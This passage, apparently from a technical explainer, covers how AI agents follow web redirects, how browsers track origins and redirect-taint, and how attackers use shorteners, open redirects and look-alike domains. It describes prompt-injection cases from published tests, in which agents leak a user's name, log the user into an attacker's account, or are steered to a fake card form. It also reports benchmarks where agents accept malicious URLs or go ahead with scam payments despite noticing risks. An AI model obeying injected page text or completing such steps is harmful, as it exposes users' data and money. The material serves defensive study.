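# Tracking where web content came from when an AI agent follows redirects

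## What happens when an agent opens a link

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it search the web, open pages and act on what it reads. When an agent opens a link, the text it receives often comes from a different address than the one in the link. For example, a search engine may count the click before passing it on, or a short address may stand in for a long one. Each of these steps is a redirect, an instruction from a server or a page that sends the visitor to another address. The addresses in order form a redirect chain, each step along it is a hop, and the page that finally loads is the landing page. The chain is part of the page's provenance, the record of where its content came from and how it reached the agent.

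Take a user who asks an agent for the warranty terms of a camera. The agent searches on search.example and clicks a result that looks like the manufacturer's support page. (Internet standards reserve names ending in .example for illustrations, so none of these hosts exists.) The click passes through four addresses:

1. search.example/click, where the search engine counts clicks
2. short.example/a7Q, a short address that somebody created for a longer one
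3. maker.example/go, a forwarding page on the camera maker's real site
4. maker-help.example/warranty, where a page of warranty terms loads

The maker does not own the last of these. Somebody else registered a name that resembles the maker's.

### Addresses, and what encryption proves

The maker's real help page might have the address `https://help.maker.example:443/warranty`. It consists of a scheme (https, the encrypted form of the web's protocol), a host name (help.maker.example), a port (443, which browsers assume for https and usually leave out) and a path (/warranty). The scheme, host name and port together make up the origin, here `https://help.maker.example:443`. Two addresses that differ in any of these three parts have different origins, as web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*, a guide for web developers, shows. Browsers base their security on the origin. WHATWG's *Loading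 web pages*, a chapter of the HTML standard, treats pages that share an origin as mutually trusted and equal in authority, and pages from different origins as potentially hostile to each other.

A site is a coarser unit than an origin. It consists of a registrable domain, which is the part of a name that somebody can buy, and all its subdomains. For example, help.maker.example and www.maker.example have different origins but belong to the same site, maker.example. Current browser rules also compare the scheme. Browsers find the registrable domain by looking up the name's ending in a maintained list, the Public Suffix List. Counting dots would not work, because endings such as co.jp and github.io are shared by many unrelated owners.

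Only the owner of maker.example can create help.maker.example, but anybody could buy a name like maker-help.example. A browser treats the two names as unrelated.

A page can be entirely fraudulent even when the connection to it is encrypted. When a browser connects over https, the server presents a certificate, a signed file that ties a cryptographic key to a domain name. Let's Encrypt (2015), a nonprofit that issues free certificates, explained that the kind it issues shows only that the key belongs to the domain, not who runs the site or what it publishes. A secure connection to maker-help.example therefore proves that the response came from that domain and that nobody altered it on the way.

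Many people think a browser's padlock icon means more than it does. Bitdefender, reporting on Chrome's decision to retire the icon, cited 2021 Google research in which only 11% of Chrome users understood it correctly. Most phishing sites, the fake pages that trick visitors into giving up passwords or money, also use https. Netcraft, an internet security company, documented one at www.instagram.com-getid.com, where the registrable domain is com-getid.com and Instagram's name is only part of the subdomain.

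### How a redirect works

Most redirects come from the server. Instead of a page, it returns a status code in the 300s and a Location header containing the next address. IETF's *HTTP Semantics*, the standard for the web's basic protocol, defines the five codes that matter here. Codes 301 and 308 mean that the resource has moved permanently. Codes 302 and 307 mean that it has moved temporarily, so the visitor should keep using the old address in future. Code 303 points to another resource that can serve as an indirect answer, and the standard states that the new address is not equivalent to the old one.

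Redirects differ in how they treat a submitted form. Browsers submit many forms with a POST request and ask for ordinary pages with a GET request. After a 301 or 302 redirect, most clients switch from POST to GET, according to http.dev's *HTTP Redirections*, and don't send the form's contents to the new address. After a 307 or 308, the client repeats the POST with the form's contents, so an agent that submits a user's details to one host can end up sending them to another.

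The standard lets client software follow a Location header automatically. The client should switch to the new address and drop or replace headers that it generated for the old host, including cookies and login credentials. The standard only advises the client to consider removing headers that the calling program added, so an access key that an agent attaches to its requests has weaker protection.

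Any server can send a 301 redirect to any address without the consent of the host at that address. A redirect is therefore evidence about the server that sent it and very little else.

A page can also redirect without any of these codes. A meta refresh is an HTML tag that makes the browser load another address after a set number of seconds, often zero. A script in the page can do the same, either immediately or after checking what kind of visitor has arrived. In HTTP, both look like ordinary pages that loaded successfully. A program that does not run scripts will stop at a nearly empty page where a browser would continue, so the same link can have two different landing pages.

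Several kinds of address turn up so often in redirect chains that they have names:

- **Link shortener:** a service that gives out a short address which redirects to a longer one. In the example this is short.example.
- **Link wrapper:** an address at a search engine or security service that counts or scans a click and then redirects to the real destination, as search.example/click does.
- **Open redirect:** a page on a legitimate site that forwards visitors to any address named in the link. The full link to the maker's page might read maker.example/go?to=maker-help.example/warranty, and changing the part after "to=" changes where it leads.
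- **Look-alike domain:** a domain name chosen to pass for another organisation's, such as maker-help.example.
- **Mirror:** a copy of a site or document at a different address, with or without the publisher's consent. If maker-help.example had copied the real warranty word for word, it would be a mirror as well as a look-alike.

Link shorteners and wrappers have many legitimate uses, and open redirects usually begin as a convenience, but attackers regularly use them too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason why a list of trusted sites is not enough. A link can start at a reputable domain and redirect to an attacker's site, and a check that looks only at the first domain will let it through.

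### What the agent sees of the path

Agents reach the web in two main ways. One is a fetch tool, a function that retrieves the text of an address for the model without displaying a browser page. OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, part of the documentation for an agent program, describes a typical one. The tool sends a plain GET request, extracts the readable text and runs no scripts. It repeats its checks at each redirect and by default follows at most three, the same number as in the camera example.

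Tools differ in how much of the redirect route they report. Featherless' *WebFetchResult*, a reference page for agent developers, lists the final address after any redirects, the status code, the content type and the text. An agent with this tool would learn that it had landed on maker-help.example, but not that a link shortener and the maker's own site had sent it there. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, which documents a tool developers can switch on for the Claude models, lists the address fetched, the content and the time of retrieval. It also lists no field for the intermediate addresses.

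Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, has a different fetch tool that is stricter about redirects. According to Anthropic's documentation as of September 2026, the tool does not follow a redirect to another host. It returns a note with the original address and the target, and the model has to make a second call to continue. The camera chain would take four calls, and every change of host would be visible. Mikhail Shilkov watched the program run and found that it follows redirects within one host without returning a note (*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools*, 2025).

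Claude gets more direct information about the redirects leading to a page than about the page's content. According to Anthropic's current documentation, a separate model call reads the text of most pages, and Claude receives only an answer to its question.

An agentic browser is a full web browser in which an AI agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user. It runs scripts and obeys meta refresh tags, so it follows the whole redirect chain. At the end, the address bar shows only maker-help.example/warranty. The browser's code handled every hop, but that does not automatically give the model the list of hops. The larger difference from a fetch tool is that the agent makes requests as the user. Trail of Bits, a security firm that attacked several of these products, reports in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that they automatically reuse the user's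 cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in, for the agent's requests.

### Prompt injection and trust labels

A false warranty page could misinform the user. It could also contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that an agent reading it takes it for an instruction. Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the web page as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. In one of Trail of Bits' tests, a short document posted online contained instructions for the agent to write the user's name into a web address and open it. The agent did, which sent the name to the server at that address.

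*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what influenced an agent, treats prompt injection as a problem of information flow. On this view the system around the model should keep track of which data came from the user and which from outside, and should stop outside data from steering sensitive actions. The usual instrument is a trust label, a mark that software attaches to data to record how far to trust its source or who may receive it. Data with high integrity is free from the influence of untrusted parties. Under label propagation, anything derived from labelled data takes on its labels, so a summary of an untrusted page is untrusted as well. (Browsers keep a related mark, called taint, on requests that redirects have carried across origins.)

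*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records whether the value of each argument in every tool call came from the user's prompt or from the result of an earlier call. If the agent emails the user a repair centre's phone number, the record identifies the fetch that supplied the number. If the system cannot identify a value's source, it treats the value as hostile.

Such a label can't be more accurate than the record it is based on. If the fetch tool recorded only the address that the agent first requested, the false warranty would be labeled with the search engine's name, or with the maker's name if the agent had started from the maker's open redirect.

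### Three questions about one page

For the camera page, asking whether the link was safe combines three questions, and the evidence for each is in a different place.

Only the landing page's origin bears directly on who wrote the text, and it identifies a publisher, not an author. Whoever runs maker-help.example may have invented the terms, or copied the real ones and changed a phone number. The page's own claims can't establish who wrote it. For example, the server could send a Content-Location header that presents the text as a copy of a page at maker.example, but the IETF standard warns that such a claim about another address can't be trusted unless it is verified by other means.

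**Who chose the destination?** Answering this requires looking at the earlier hops. Whoever created the short link chose the destination by writing the look-alike's address into the link. The maker's forwarding page sends visitors to whatever address the link contains. The search engine also contributed by listing the result.

Who chose a link is a separate question from who wrote the page it opens, because an attacker can send an agent to a page whose content is entirely authentic. Trail of Bits built a page with a hidden instruction to open a login link for a genuine service. When asked to summarise the page, the agent opened the link and silently logged the user into an account that the testers controlled.

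Each host in the redirect chain received its own request before the agent had read any of the warranty.

| Address | What its operator can learn |
|---|---|
| search.example/click | The search words and the result the agent picked |
| short.example/a7Q | That somebody followed this short link, when, and from which network address |
| maker.example/go | The full link, including the forwarding target; from an agentic browser, possibly also the user's login cookie |
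| maker-help.example/warranty | That a visitor arrived, with what software, and anything that an earlier step wrote into the address |

The last entry is the dangerous one because a web address can carry data as well as a destination. OpenAI notes that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request, and Anthropic warns that publishers may keep any parameters in an address that Claude fetches from their sites. If an injected instruction had put the user's email address into the link, the site would have received it as soon as the agent opened the link, even if the warranty terms were accurate.

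Even the host name in a link can leak data. Trail of Bits leaked data through made-up subdomains of wikipedia.org, a domain on the products' allow-lists (domains an agent may open without asking). Looking up a host name sends it across the network, where an eavesdropper can read it if the lookup is unencrypted. This works even if Wikipedia has done nothing wrong and has no page at that address.

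## How browsers keep track of a request across redirects

When the camera link loads, the browser gives the warranty page the origin `https://maker-help.example`, just as it would if the user had typed the page's address. The browser also records the redirects that led there, but it stores that record separately from the page and uses it mainly to decide what information to send to the servers along the way.

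### Why the final address sets the origin

Under the same-origin policy, a page's scripts can read the stored data and open pages of their own origin, but not those of another origin unless its server allows it. After a chain of redirects, the page's origin is that of the last server, because that server supplied the page and the earlier ones supplied only an address.

Both alternatives would be worse. If a page took the origin of an earlier address, scripts from maker-help.example would run as maker.example and could read the user's account. Any site with an open redirect would then expose its users' accounts to whoever wrote the link. If earlier hops reduced a page's authority instead, a bank's page could not use the bank's data when a customer arrived through a link shortener.

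The rule works for keeping one site's data away from another site's scripts, but it gives no reason to believe the warranty terms. IETF's *Cookies* (2025), the current specification for cookies, describes the address bar as the only signal users can reasonably rely on when deciding whether to trust a site. An agent likewise has to compare the site name it expected with the one it got.

WHATWG's *Fetch*, the standard for how browsers make requests, defines the record of a request's path through redirects. It also defines what happens when a redirect's Location header has no fragment (the part of an address after a # sign): the browser carries over the fragment from the previous address. Whoever wrote the first link can therefore put text into the final address that the last redirecting server didn't write, and the landing page's scripts can read it.

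### The URL list and the redirect-taint

Every request has a URL list, which begins with the address the browser first asked for. When a server answers with one of the five redirect codes and a usable Location header, the browser adds the new address to the end of the list and then fetches that address. It follows at most 20 redirects. When a redirect leads to a different origin, the browser removes the Authorization header, which can carry a password or an access key.

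A request also has an initiator (WHATWG calls it the request's origin), which is the origin of the page that started the request. The initiator stays the same throughout the chain. Kelly (2021) explained that Chrome doesn't change it and uses the list of addresses to adjust the headers it sends.

From the initiator and the URL list the browser computes a value called the redirect-taint, which is same-origin, same-site or cross-site. It starts at same-origin. The browser then goes through the list and compares each address with the one before it:

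1. If the two addresses are on different sites, and the earlier one is not on the initiator's site either, the taint is cross-site and the calculation stops.
2. If the two addresses have different origins, and the earlier one does not have the initiator's origin either, the taint becomes same-site and the calculation continues.
3. Otherwise the taint stays as it was.

npm1 (2019) asked why the second half of each condition was necessary if the point was to detect cross-origin redirects. Van Kesteren (2019), the standard's editor, replied with a case that it leaves untainted, in which one address on a site requests a second address on the same site, and the second redirects to another site.

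If a page on site A requests an address on A that redirects to an unrelated site, B, the taint is still same-origin. The origin has changed, but the redirect came from A, which is also the initiator. If B then redirects back to A, the taint becomes cross-site because that redirect came from B, which is not the initiator. This happens even though the chain begins and ends at A.

In the camera example, the agent clicked a link on the search results page, so the initiator is `https://search.example`. The redirect from search.example to short.example crosses sites but leaves no taint, because the search engine redirected the browser from its own page. The redirect from short.example to maker.example makes the taint cross-site, because somebody other than the search engine now controls where the request goes. No later redirect can undo the taint.

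The taint therefore depends on how the redirecting server is related to the initiator. It doesn't count cross-origin hops, and a redirect within B's own origin adds nothing to it, although B chose that address too. It also doesn't show how closely the destination is related to the initiator. If a page on www.maker.example requests help.maker.example, and that host redirects to an unrelated site, the taint is only same-site.

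### Headers and policies that depend on the chain

The Origin header tells a server which origin a request comes from. Browsers send it when a script requests data from another origin and with most requests that submit data. They omit it when someone follows a link. If the redirect-taint is anything other than same-origin, the browser sends "null" instead of the initiator's origin.

Without this rule, B could make a request appear to be one that A intended. Suppose a page on A submits a form to B, and B uses a 307 redirect to send the submission on to a third site, C. If the header still named A, C might accept the form as one A meant to send there, when in fact B chose the recipient. After a single redirect from A to B, the header does name A, because A chose B. A browser test in Mozilla's Firefox source code checks for this with all five redirect codes.

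A second header, Sec-Fetch-Site, describes the relation between the initiator and the addresses in the list. W3C's *Fetch Metadata Request Headers* (2021) introduced it so that a server can refuse suspicious requests before processing them. For example, a bank's server can reject a request to its money transfer page that came from an image tag on another site. Scripts can't set or change the header, so a hostile page can't forge it.

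Sec-Fetch-Site is stricter than the redirect-taint. The browser compares every address in the list with the initiator, so a plain redirect from A to B already counts as cross-site, even if a later redirect returns to A. The two records use the same three values because bvandersloot-mozilla (2025) chose the taint's values to match the header while working on replacing an older yes-or-no taint.

For the camera chain the browser would compute the following:

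| Request to | Redirect-taint | Sec-Fetch-Site | Origin header, if the browser sends one |
|---|---|---|---|
| search.example/click | same-origin | same-origin | `https://search.example` |
| short.example/a7Q | same-origin | cross-site | `https://search.example` |
| maker.example/go | cross-site | cross-site | null |
| maker-help.example/warranty | cross-site | cross-site | null |

The last two rows, for the maker's real site and the look-alike, are identical because the browser records who directed the request but doesn't check whether they are trustworthy.

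Content Security Policy also treats redirected requests differently. A server sends this policy with a page to list the places from which the page may load images, scripts and other parts. An entry can include a path. Suppose a page's policy allows images from short.example and maker.example/photos/. If the page directly requests an image at maker.example/account/, the browser blocks it. If the page instead requests short.example/a7Q, which redirects to the same image, the browser loads the image because, after a redirect, it ignores the path in the policy and checks only the scheme, host and port.

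Browsers deliberately don't check paths after a redirect, to protect other sites from a hostile page. Some sites redirect a logged-in visitor to an address that contains the visitor's name. A page's owner writes its policy, so if browsers checked paths after a redirect, a hostile owner could list one possible path after another in the policy and learn the visitor's name from which requests went through. WHATWG takes a similar precaution with reports about responses, which carry the first address in the URL list and not the last.

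### Cookies and the whole chain

Browser makers have also tried to make cookies depend on every hop in a redirect chain, but this broke much of the web. A site can give a cookie a SameSite attribute to limit when the browser sends it. The browser sends a cookie marked Strict only with requests from the same site. It also sends one marked Lax when someone follows an ordinary link from another site. A cookie marked None has no such limit, and the specification treats an unmarked cookie much like a Lax one. The attribute defends against cross-site request forgery, in which one site causes the browser to send a request to another site where the user is logged in.

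Redirects complicate this defence. Suppose a page on site A requests site B, and B redirects to A. The request starts and ends at A, so it looks same-site, but B chose the final address. An engineer on a Mozilla bug report said the reason for checking the whole redirect chain in Firefox was that a redirect from another origin back to the site might be a forgery attack. According to the change log in *Cookies* (Bingler, 2023), version 8 of the new cookie specification adopted the idea. Under that rule, any cross-site hop would make the request cross-site.

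Chrome's developers built the check and then switched it off by default because sites stopped working, as Chromium's *SameSite cookies*, the note accompanying that change, explains. They intended to turn it on again later. Their tests show how much depends on it. Each test sets four cookies on site A (Strict, Lax, None and unmarked) and sends the browser from A to B and back to A:

| Where the page loads | With the chain check | Without it |
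|---|---|---|
| In the main window | All except Strict | All four |
| In a frame embedded in a page on A | None only | All four |

Firefox ran into the same problem when its developers began to treat unmarked cookies as Lax. Many sites broke, and the investigation showed that Chrome had been more lenient than the specification for a year. dveditz proposed a compromise in *Send laxByDefault cookies on boomerang-redirects; continue to block explicit SameSite cookies*, and Firefox adopted it in version 109. Whether Firefox sends cookies explicitly marked Strict or Lax still depends on the whole redirect chain. For unmarked cookies, it compares only the final address with the site that started the request.

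The standards have not fully settled whether a redirect through another site makes a request cross-site. In its November 2023 slides, *Cookies* (IETF, 2023), the working group still listed the chain check as an open issue and blamed it for "copious site breakage". The version that the IETF's steering group approved two years later, announced in *Protocol Action* (IESG, 2025), no longer includes the check. Under that version, a request is same-site if its current address belongs to the same site as the page that made it, regardless of any redirects in between. WHATWG's current text does use the redirect-taint, but only after handling ordinary links that open in the main window. It therefore applies to cases such as embedded frames, where the browser withholds cookies marked Strict or Lax if the taint is cross-site. Van Kesteren and Hofmann are drafting a successor specification, *Cookies*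 (2026).

For an agent, the difference matters on sites where strangers can post links. Suppose the user is logged in at maker.example, and the agent reads a comment on the maker's forum with a short link that redirects back to an account page at maker.example. Under the approved IETF definition, this is a same-site request, so the browser sends even the Strict cookies to an address that the commenter chose. The IETF specification warns that attackers can combine same-site requests with redirect abuse, and advises sites not to rely on SameSite alone.

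The way an agentic browser opens a link could weaken these protections further. If the agent clicks a link on a page, that page is the initiator. If the browser's software opens the address as though the user had typed it, there may be no initiating page. The cookie specification treats a request without one as same-site, and the rules for Sec-Fetch-Site give it the value "none" at every hop. W3C considers it reasonable for servers to trust that value because it reflects the user's direct intent, but an address the agent took from a hostile page does not reflect that intent. W3C acknowledges in its draft that its definition of a user-initiated request is poor and leaves the details to each browser, so the makers of an agentic browser have to decide which of its requests count as user-initiated.

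### Why pages cannot see the addresses in between

A script that fetches an address can get the final address and check whether any redirect took place, but it can't read the addresses in between. If the script turns off automatic redirects, it gets a response with no status code, headers or body, which is almost indistinguishable from a network failure.

Browsers hide redirect addresses from scripts because an address can contain a secret. In WHATWG's example, a site recognises a user by a cookie that scripts cannot read, then redirects the browser to another site with a secret code in the address. If the browser revealed that address to scripts, an attacker who had managed to run a script on the first site could take the code without needing to read the cookie.

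A browser can give a page its loading time, but timing details about redirects could reveal something about the sites that sent them. The browser therefore keeps the permissions each redirecting server gave, so it can check whether all of them allow the landing page's origin access to those details.

*URLs of intermediary redirects are leakable in practice (same-origin)* (ukusormus, November 2025) describes a way around this secrecy that worked in both Chrome and Firefox. A script can always read the final address, so the attacker makes the server fail partway through the chain, and the address where it failed becomes the final one. By repeating this, the attacker can read the chain one address at a time.

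The attack needs a script already running on the target site, so not every page can use it to read the user's redirects. An attacker who can run such a script can already do a great deal on that site. The attack works mainly on redirects within the site, and addresses on other origins leak only if every server involved is configured to share its responses, including its error pages. ukusormus concluded that the browsers were working as designed and suggested that the standard state explicitly that hiding these addresses is not a security boundary against such a script.

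Like the page's scripts, an agent that works only from the page can't learn about short.example or maker.example, because its text, its layout and a screenshot of it contain nothing about them. Asking the model to look more carefully won't help, nor will running a script inside the page. The agent should not imitate the attack to find out.

The browser itself has the whole list of redirects, however. Software that controls a browser from outside can follow a request through WebDriver BiDi, a browser automation protocol that keeps the same identifier for a request across all its redirects. Chrome's checks on where an agent may navigate also run in the browser, not in the page. A fetch tool that runs no scripts has even less reason to hide the redirects, because the page can't run code to read them. Its developer can record each Location header as it arrives.

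Passing that record to the model in full would bring back part of the original problem. If an intermediate address contains a login code and the landing page contains a prompt injection, an attacker could use the injected text to instruct the model to repeat the code in its next request. The tool could instead give the model only the host names, which would usually be enough to identify who controlled the redirects, and keep the full addresses in a log that the model never reads.

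### Where the browser's record ends

The URL list covers only redirects signaled by HTTP status codes. When a page redirects with a meta refresh or a script, the browser starts a new request, with a new list and that page as the initiator.

If the maker's forwarding page used a script instead of a 302, the request to maker-help.example would have a URL list with one entry, an initiator of maker.example, and a redirect-taint of same-origin. The request would no longer include any record of the search engine or the short link. If it carried an Origin header, the value would be the maker's origin.

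This is acceptable for the browser's purposes. When a page on B uses a script to forward the visitor to A, that page becomes the initiator, so A can still detect that the request came from another site, and B can't disguise the request as one from A. But software that tracks how an agent reached a page also needs the earlier steps, so it has to join the lists itself by recording which page started each new request.

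Much of this protection also ends once the page has loaded. When a link from another site opens a page, the browser withholds the destination site's Strict cookies from the first request, but the page's own requests for images and data then count as same-site and carry those cookies. The IETF makes an exception for the refresh button. If someone reaches a page from another site and presses refresh, the browser still treats the request as cross-site, because otherwise the refresh would send the cookies it had just withheld. A reload started by the page itself counts as same-site.

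The browser doesn't attach any of these marks to the text of the page. It sends the Origin and Sec-Fetch-Site headers to the servers. It keeps the redirect-taint with its internal copy of the response and uses it for decisions such as whether to include the status code in a timing report. An agent that copies a phone number from the warranty page gets only the digits, so a trust label can reflect the redirect chain only if other software saved the chain while the page was loading.

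## How attackers use shorteners, open redirects and look-alike domains

An attacker who owns maker-help.example could send people straight there. Routing them through a search engine, a short link and the maker's forwarding page takes more work, but it can hide the destination and let the attacker change it later or send different visitors to different pages.

### What an attacker gains from extra hops

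Attackers can make a link look familiar by starting the redirect chain at a domain people recognise. A short link shows only the shortener's domain and a code, and *Comprehensive List of User Deception Techniques in Emails* (2026) suggests that people may be more neutral about a known shortener than about an unknown domain. An open redirect is more convincing because the link begins with the trusted organisation's real domain. A search engine's click-tracking link can disguise the destination in a similar way, as a flaw involving Bing links in ChatGPT showed.

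Shorteners are common in scam messages sent to phones. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study based on Reddit data, found them in every category of scam it covered. Shopping scams and fake requests to verify an account or payment used the most shorteners that were still active.

In June and July 2025, attackers hid phishing pages behind the link wrappers of two email security companies, Proofpoint and Intermedia, according to Cloudflare's *Attackers abusing Proofpoint & Intermedia link wrapping to deliver phishing payloads* (2025). Each wrapper blocks destinations that its company already knows to be malicious, but a link to a new phishing page can pass the scan and still carry the company's name. Crouse (2025) reported in *Attackers Use Proofpoint and Intermedia Link Wrapping to Hide Malicious URLs* that the links led to pages that stole Microsoft 365 logins. An agent can infer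 from a wrapper that a mail system processed the link, but not that the destination is safe.

Redirects also let an attacker change a link's destination after sharing it. Stringhini, Kruegel and Vigna (2013) point out in *Shady Paths* that attackers can replace any intermediate step in a chain without editing the pages that contain the original links. A short link could lead to a harmless page while a mail filter scans it and to a phishing page an hour later. Lists of known phishing sites are often updated too slowly to help. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite research in *ScamWorld* in which Google Safe Browsing, the list behind many browser warnings, flagged fewer than one in five phishing sites and took 4.5 days on average to do so.

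A redirecting server can also send different visitors to different destinations. Showing visitors different content to deceive some of them is called cloaking. The server can tell visitors apart by their network address or by the User-Agent string, a name that browsers and other programs send with each request. *A Whole New World* (2025) explains that the server can also combine details such as installed fonts, screen resolution and language settings into a fingerprint. Attackers have mostly used cloaking to show security scanners a harmless page and people a malicious one.

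In *WARNINGBIRD*, Lee and Kim (2012) traced one such operation on Twitter. On a single day in July 2011, a 1% sample of tweets included 6,585 different accounts and short addresses linking to it. All the links passed through one site that checked cookies and User-Agent strings. The site sent ordinary browsers to spam pages and sent crawlers, the programs that fetch pages automatically, to google.com.

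### Redirect chains as evidence

Lee and Kim's system, WarningBird, dealt with cloaking by analyzing the chain of redirects instead of the landing page. Attackers have a limited number of servers and reuse them, so thousands of different short links may pass through the same address. WarningBird followed every link in batches of 10,000 tweets. In each chain, it picked out the address that occurred most often across the batch, which Lee and Kim called the entry point.

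WarningBird then computed 12 features for each entry point. Five described the chains:

- their length
- how often the entry point occurred
- its position in the chain
- the number of different starting addresses
- the number of different landing pages

The other seven features described the tweets and the accounts that posted them, such as how close together the accounts were created. Chain length separated malicious links from harmless ones better than any other feature.

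In a test on a month of later tweets, WarningBird was 93.11% accurate, with 3.67% false positives and 3.21% false negatives. A program that called every address harmless would have been 95% accurate, because only 4,421 of the 96,309 addresses tested were malicious. All three of WarningBird's figures are percentages of every address tested, so the 3.21% comes to about 3,100 missed addresses, or 70% of the malicious ones.

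The false positives are harder to judge because some may have been spam that Twitter missed. Lee and Kim counted a link as malicious only if Twitter had suspended the account that posted it. When they checked a sample of the accounts flagged by the live system, they estimated that about 86% were truly suspicious.

Stringhini and colleagues tried to do without information about who had posted a link. An antivirus company gave them 388,098 redirect chains that its customers' browsers had followed in February and March 2012. Their system, SpiderWeb, combined different users' chains to the same page into a graph and computed 28 features of it. Some features described the visitors, such as how many countries and browser types they represented, and others described the route, such as whether most chains passed through one hub. Cloaking can expose an attacker, because a page reached only by people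 with one vulnerable browser has unusually uniform visitors.

In a small test of 196 graphs, 25 of them malicious, SpiderWeb caught 83% of the malicious graphs with a false-positive rate of 1.2%. On the full dataset, it flagged 3,368 addresses, including 778 that the antivirus company had missed. The researchers could not confirm that 51 of those were malicious, although they accepted as malicious many whose domains no longer existed.

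The two studies disagree about chain length. In SpiderWeb's data, a long chain was a sign of a harmless page rather than a malicious one. The difference is probably because WarningBird covered only links from tweets, while SpiderWeb covered ordinary browsing. Advertising networks send a visitor through several servers to choose an advertisement, and many sites redirect people to a login page and back. An agent that distrusted long chains would therefore flag many ordinary pages.

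Stringhini and colleagues found that a better clue was whether any step stayed on the same domain, as login redirects often do. Malicious chains tended to change domain at every step. The camera chain does too, but so would a short link to a shop in a legitimate newsletter.

When few links are malicious, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agent opens 10,000 links, 10 of them malicious. At SpiderWeb's detection and false-positive rates, it would catch about eight of the 10 and raise about 120 false alarms. A user interrupted by every alarm would soon learn to click past them.

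A single agent would not reach SpiderWeb's detection rates, because it sees only one redirect chain and SpiderWeb needed chains from several people. Without the features that described the graph and its visitors, SpiderWeb caught 15% of malicious graphs, down from 83%. A company that runs agents for many users could pool their chains, but this would reduce their privacy somewhat.

Newer data also gives little reason to treat redirects as suspicious in themselves. In *PhiShark2026* (2026), a dataset of phishing and harmless websites, redirects were common in both groups. Phishing addresses were less likely than harmless ones to end on a different host, particularly outside free hosting services. This may be because people often report the phishing page itself rather than the link that led to it, so the earlier hops would be missing. The groups differed more clearly in other ways, such as the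 amount of HTML. Outside free hosting, the median phishing page had 30.4 KB, compared with 78.8 KB for the median harmless page.

*MemoPhishAgent* (2026) describes a phishing detector that uses the chain more simply. It examines each redirect target separately and labels the original link malicious if any target is. A harmless target never clears a link. This seems right for the camera chain, because a link that leads to a fraudulent page is bad even though it passes through the maker's site. But the detector applies the same rule to links embedded in a page, so one bad link in a forum comment could cause the whole page to be labeled malicious.

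### Look-alike and expired domains

If an agent can't tell much from the redirect chain about where content came from, it has to rely more on the final host's name. Attackers build look-alike domains in several ways.

A misspelled domain such as makr.example catches people who type or read quickly. A domain that adds a word to the correctly spelled brand, such as maker-help.example, is harder to reject on sight because companies register similar names for their own support pages and promotions.

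A third method replaces a letter with one that looks the same, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а". The two look identical in a screenshot, but the domain name system stores non-Latin names in an encoded form beginning with "xn--", so a program can tell them apart by comparing the encoded names. An agent that reads addresses as text can therefore detect this swap better than a person can, but it has no such advantage when the attacker adds a word to the domain name.

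If the agent already knows that the maker's domain is maker.example, an exact comparison of registrable domains exposes all of these tricks. It also exposes the one Netcraft documented, in which Instagram's full name appeared as a subdomain of an unrelated site. Finding out which domain is right is harder, because the agent may be relying on the same search results that the attacker has manipulated.

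An attacker may not need a domain name similar to the real one. Wu and colleagues documented a sponsored Google result from 2026 for a television on wheels. The advertisement led to one .shop domain, which redirected to another after about a second. The second domain hosted a fake store that used the name and branding of the supermarket chain ALDI, though neither domain looked much like the real aldi.com.au.

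An expired domain is harder to detect than a look-alike because its name is the one the real owner used. Domain registrations run for a fixed period, and anyone can buy the name if the owner doesn't renew. Suppose the maker once ran its support pages at makercare.example but let the registration lapse. Links in old manuals and forum posts would now lead to the buyer's pages, and the domain might still be on allow-lists. The buyer could also get a valid certificate, since a certificate shows only control of the domain. A language model might also generate the old address from its training data and go there without following a link. The agent would need evidence about the domain's history, such as a recent change of registration or a sudden difference between archived copies and the current page.

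### Whether agents notice a deceptive address

Language models can fail to recognize a malicious address from the address alone. In *MalURLBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) took real malicious domains and added reassuring words to the subdomain, path or parameters, such as the path "this-is-a-popular-food-delivery-service". The 12 models they tested accepted between 32.9% and 99.9% of the addresses, even though the prompt told the models to watch for attacks.

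The lower figure is for GPT-3.5 Turbo after rewording. When a model resisted nearly all the addresses in a scenario, the researchers used another model to rewrite the wording and tried again. Before the rewriting, GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted only about 14%. All 12 models were more than a year old by the end of 2026. The score also counts only malicious addresses, so a model that refused every link would have received a perfect score.

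A small amount of training helped Llama 2, one of the weakest models. After Kong and colleagues fine-tuned it on 280 labelled addresses, its acceptance rate dropped from 100% to 14% in the concert scenario, but was still 61% for music recommendations.

Newer models do better when they can see the whole site, but they seem to pay little attention to its address. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites and ran agents on them using six models from 2026. At each step the agent received a screenshot and the page's text, controls and address. The researchers counted an agent as deceived if it completed the step the scam depended on, such as a payment. GPT-5.6 Luna was deceived on 11% of the sites and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 35%, with the other four models in between.

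Hiding the address raised the deception rate by only 2 percentage points across 966 matched pairs of runs on three of the models. When agents detected a scam, they cited only the address in 3.2% of their responses. Two models were explicitly allowed to consult other websites, but neither did so in 100 attempts.

The type of request mattered far more. The agents went ahead with 28% of scams that involved a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. On the false warranty page, a request for a small repair fee would probably be more dangerous than a request for the user's password.

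In 45% of the runs where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead, and it often treated the user's request as permission. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models identified 97% of the scams but wrongly flagged up to 9% of legitimate sites. Adding a sentence to the user's request saying that some websites may be scams cut deception by 24 percentage points. It also reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points, which seems worthwhile for an agent that can spend money.

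Wu and colleagues started every run on the scam site itself, so the agents had no redirect chain to consider. No one has yet tested whether a list of the earlier hosts would have helped the agents.

### Links from trusted sites and colleagues

An agent may be less careful when a link comes from a familiar site. In *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (2025), Li, Zhou and colleagues from Columbia University and the University of Maryland built a website for a fictitious refrigerator, with a form asking for credit card details. They then wrote Reddit posts that told agents to continue the user's request on that website.

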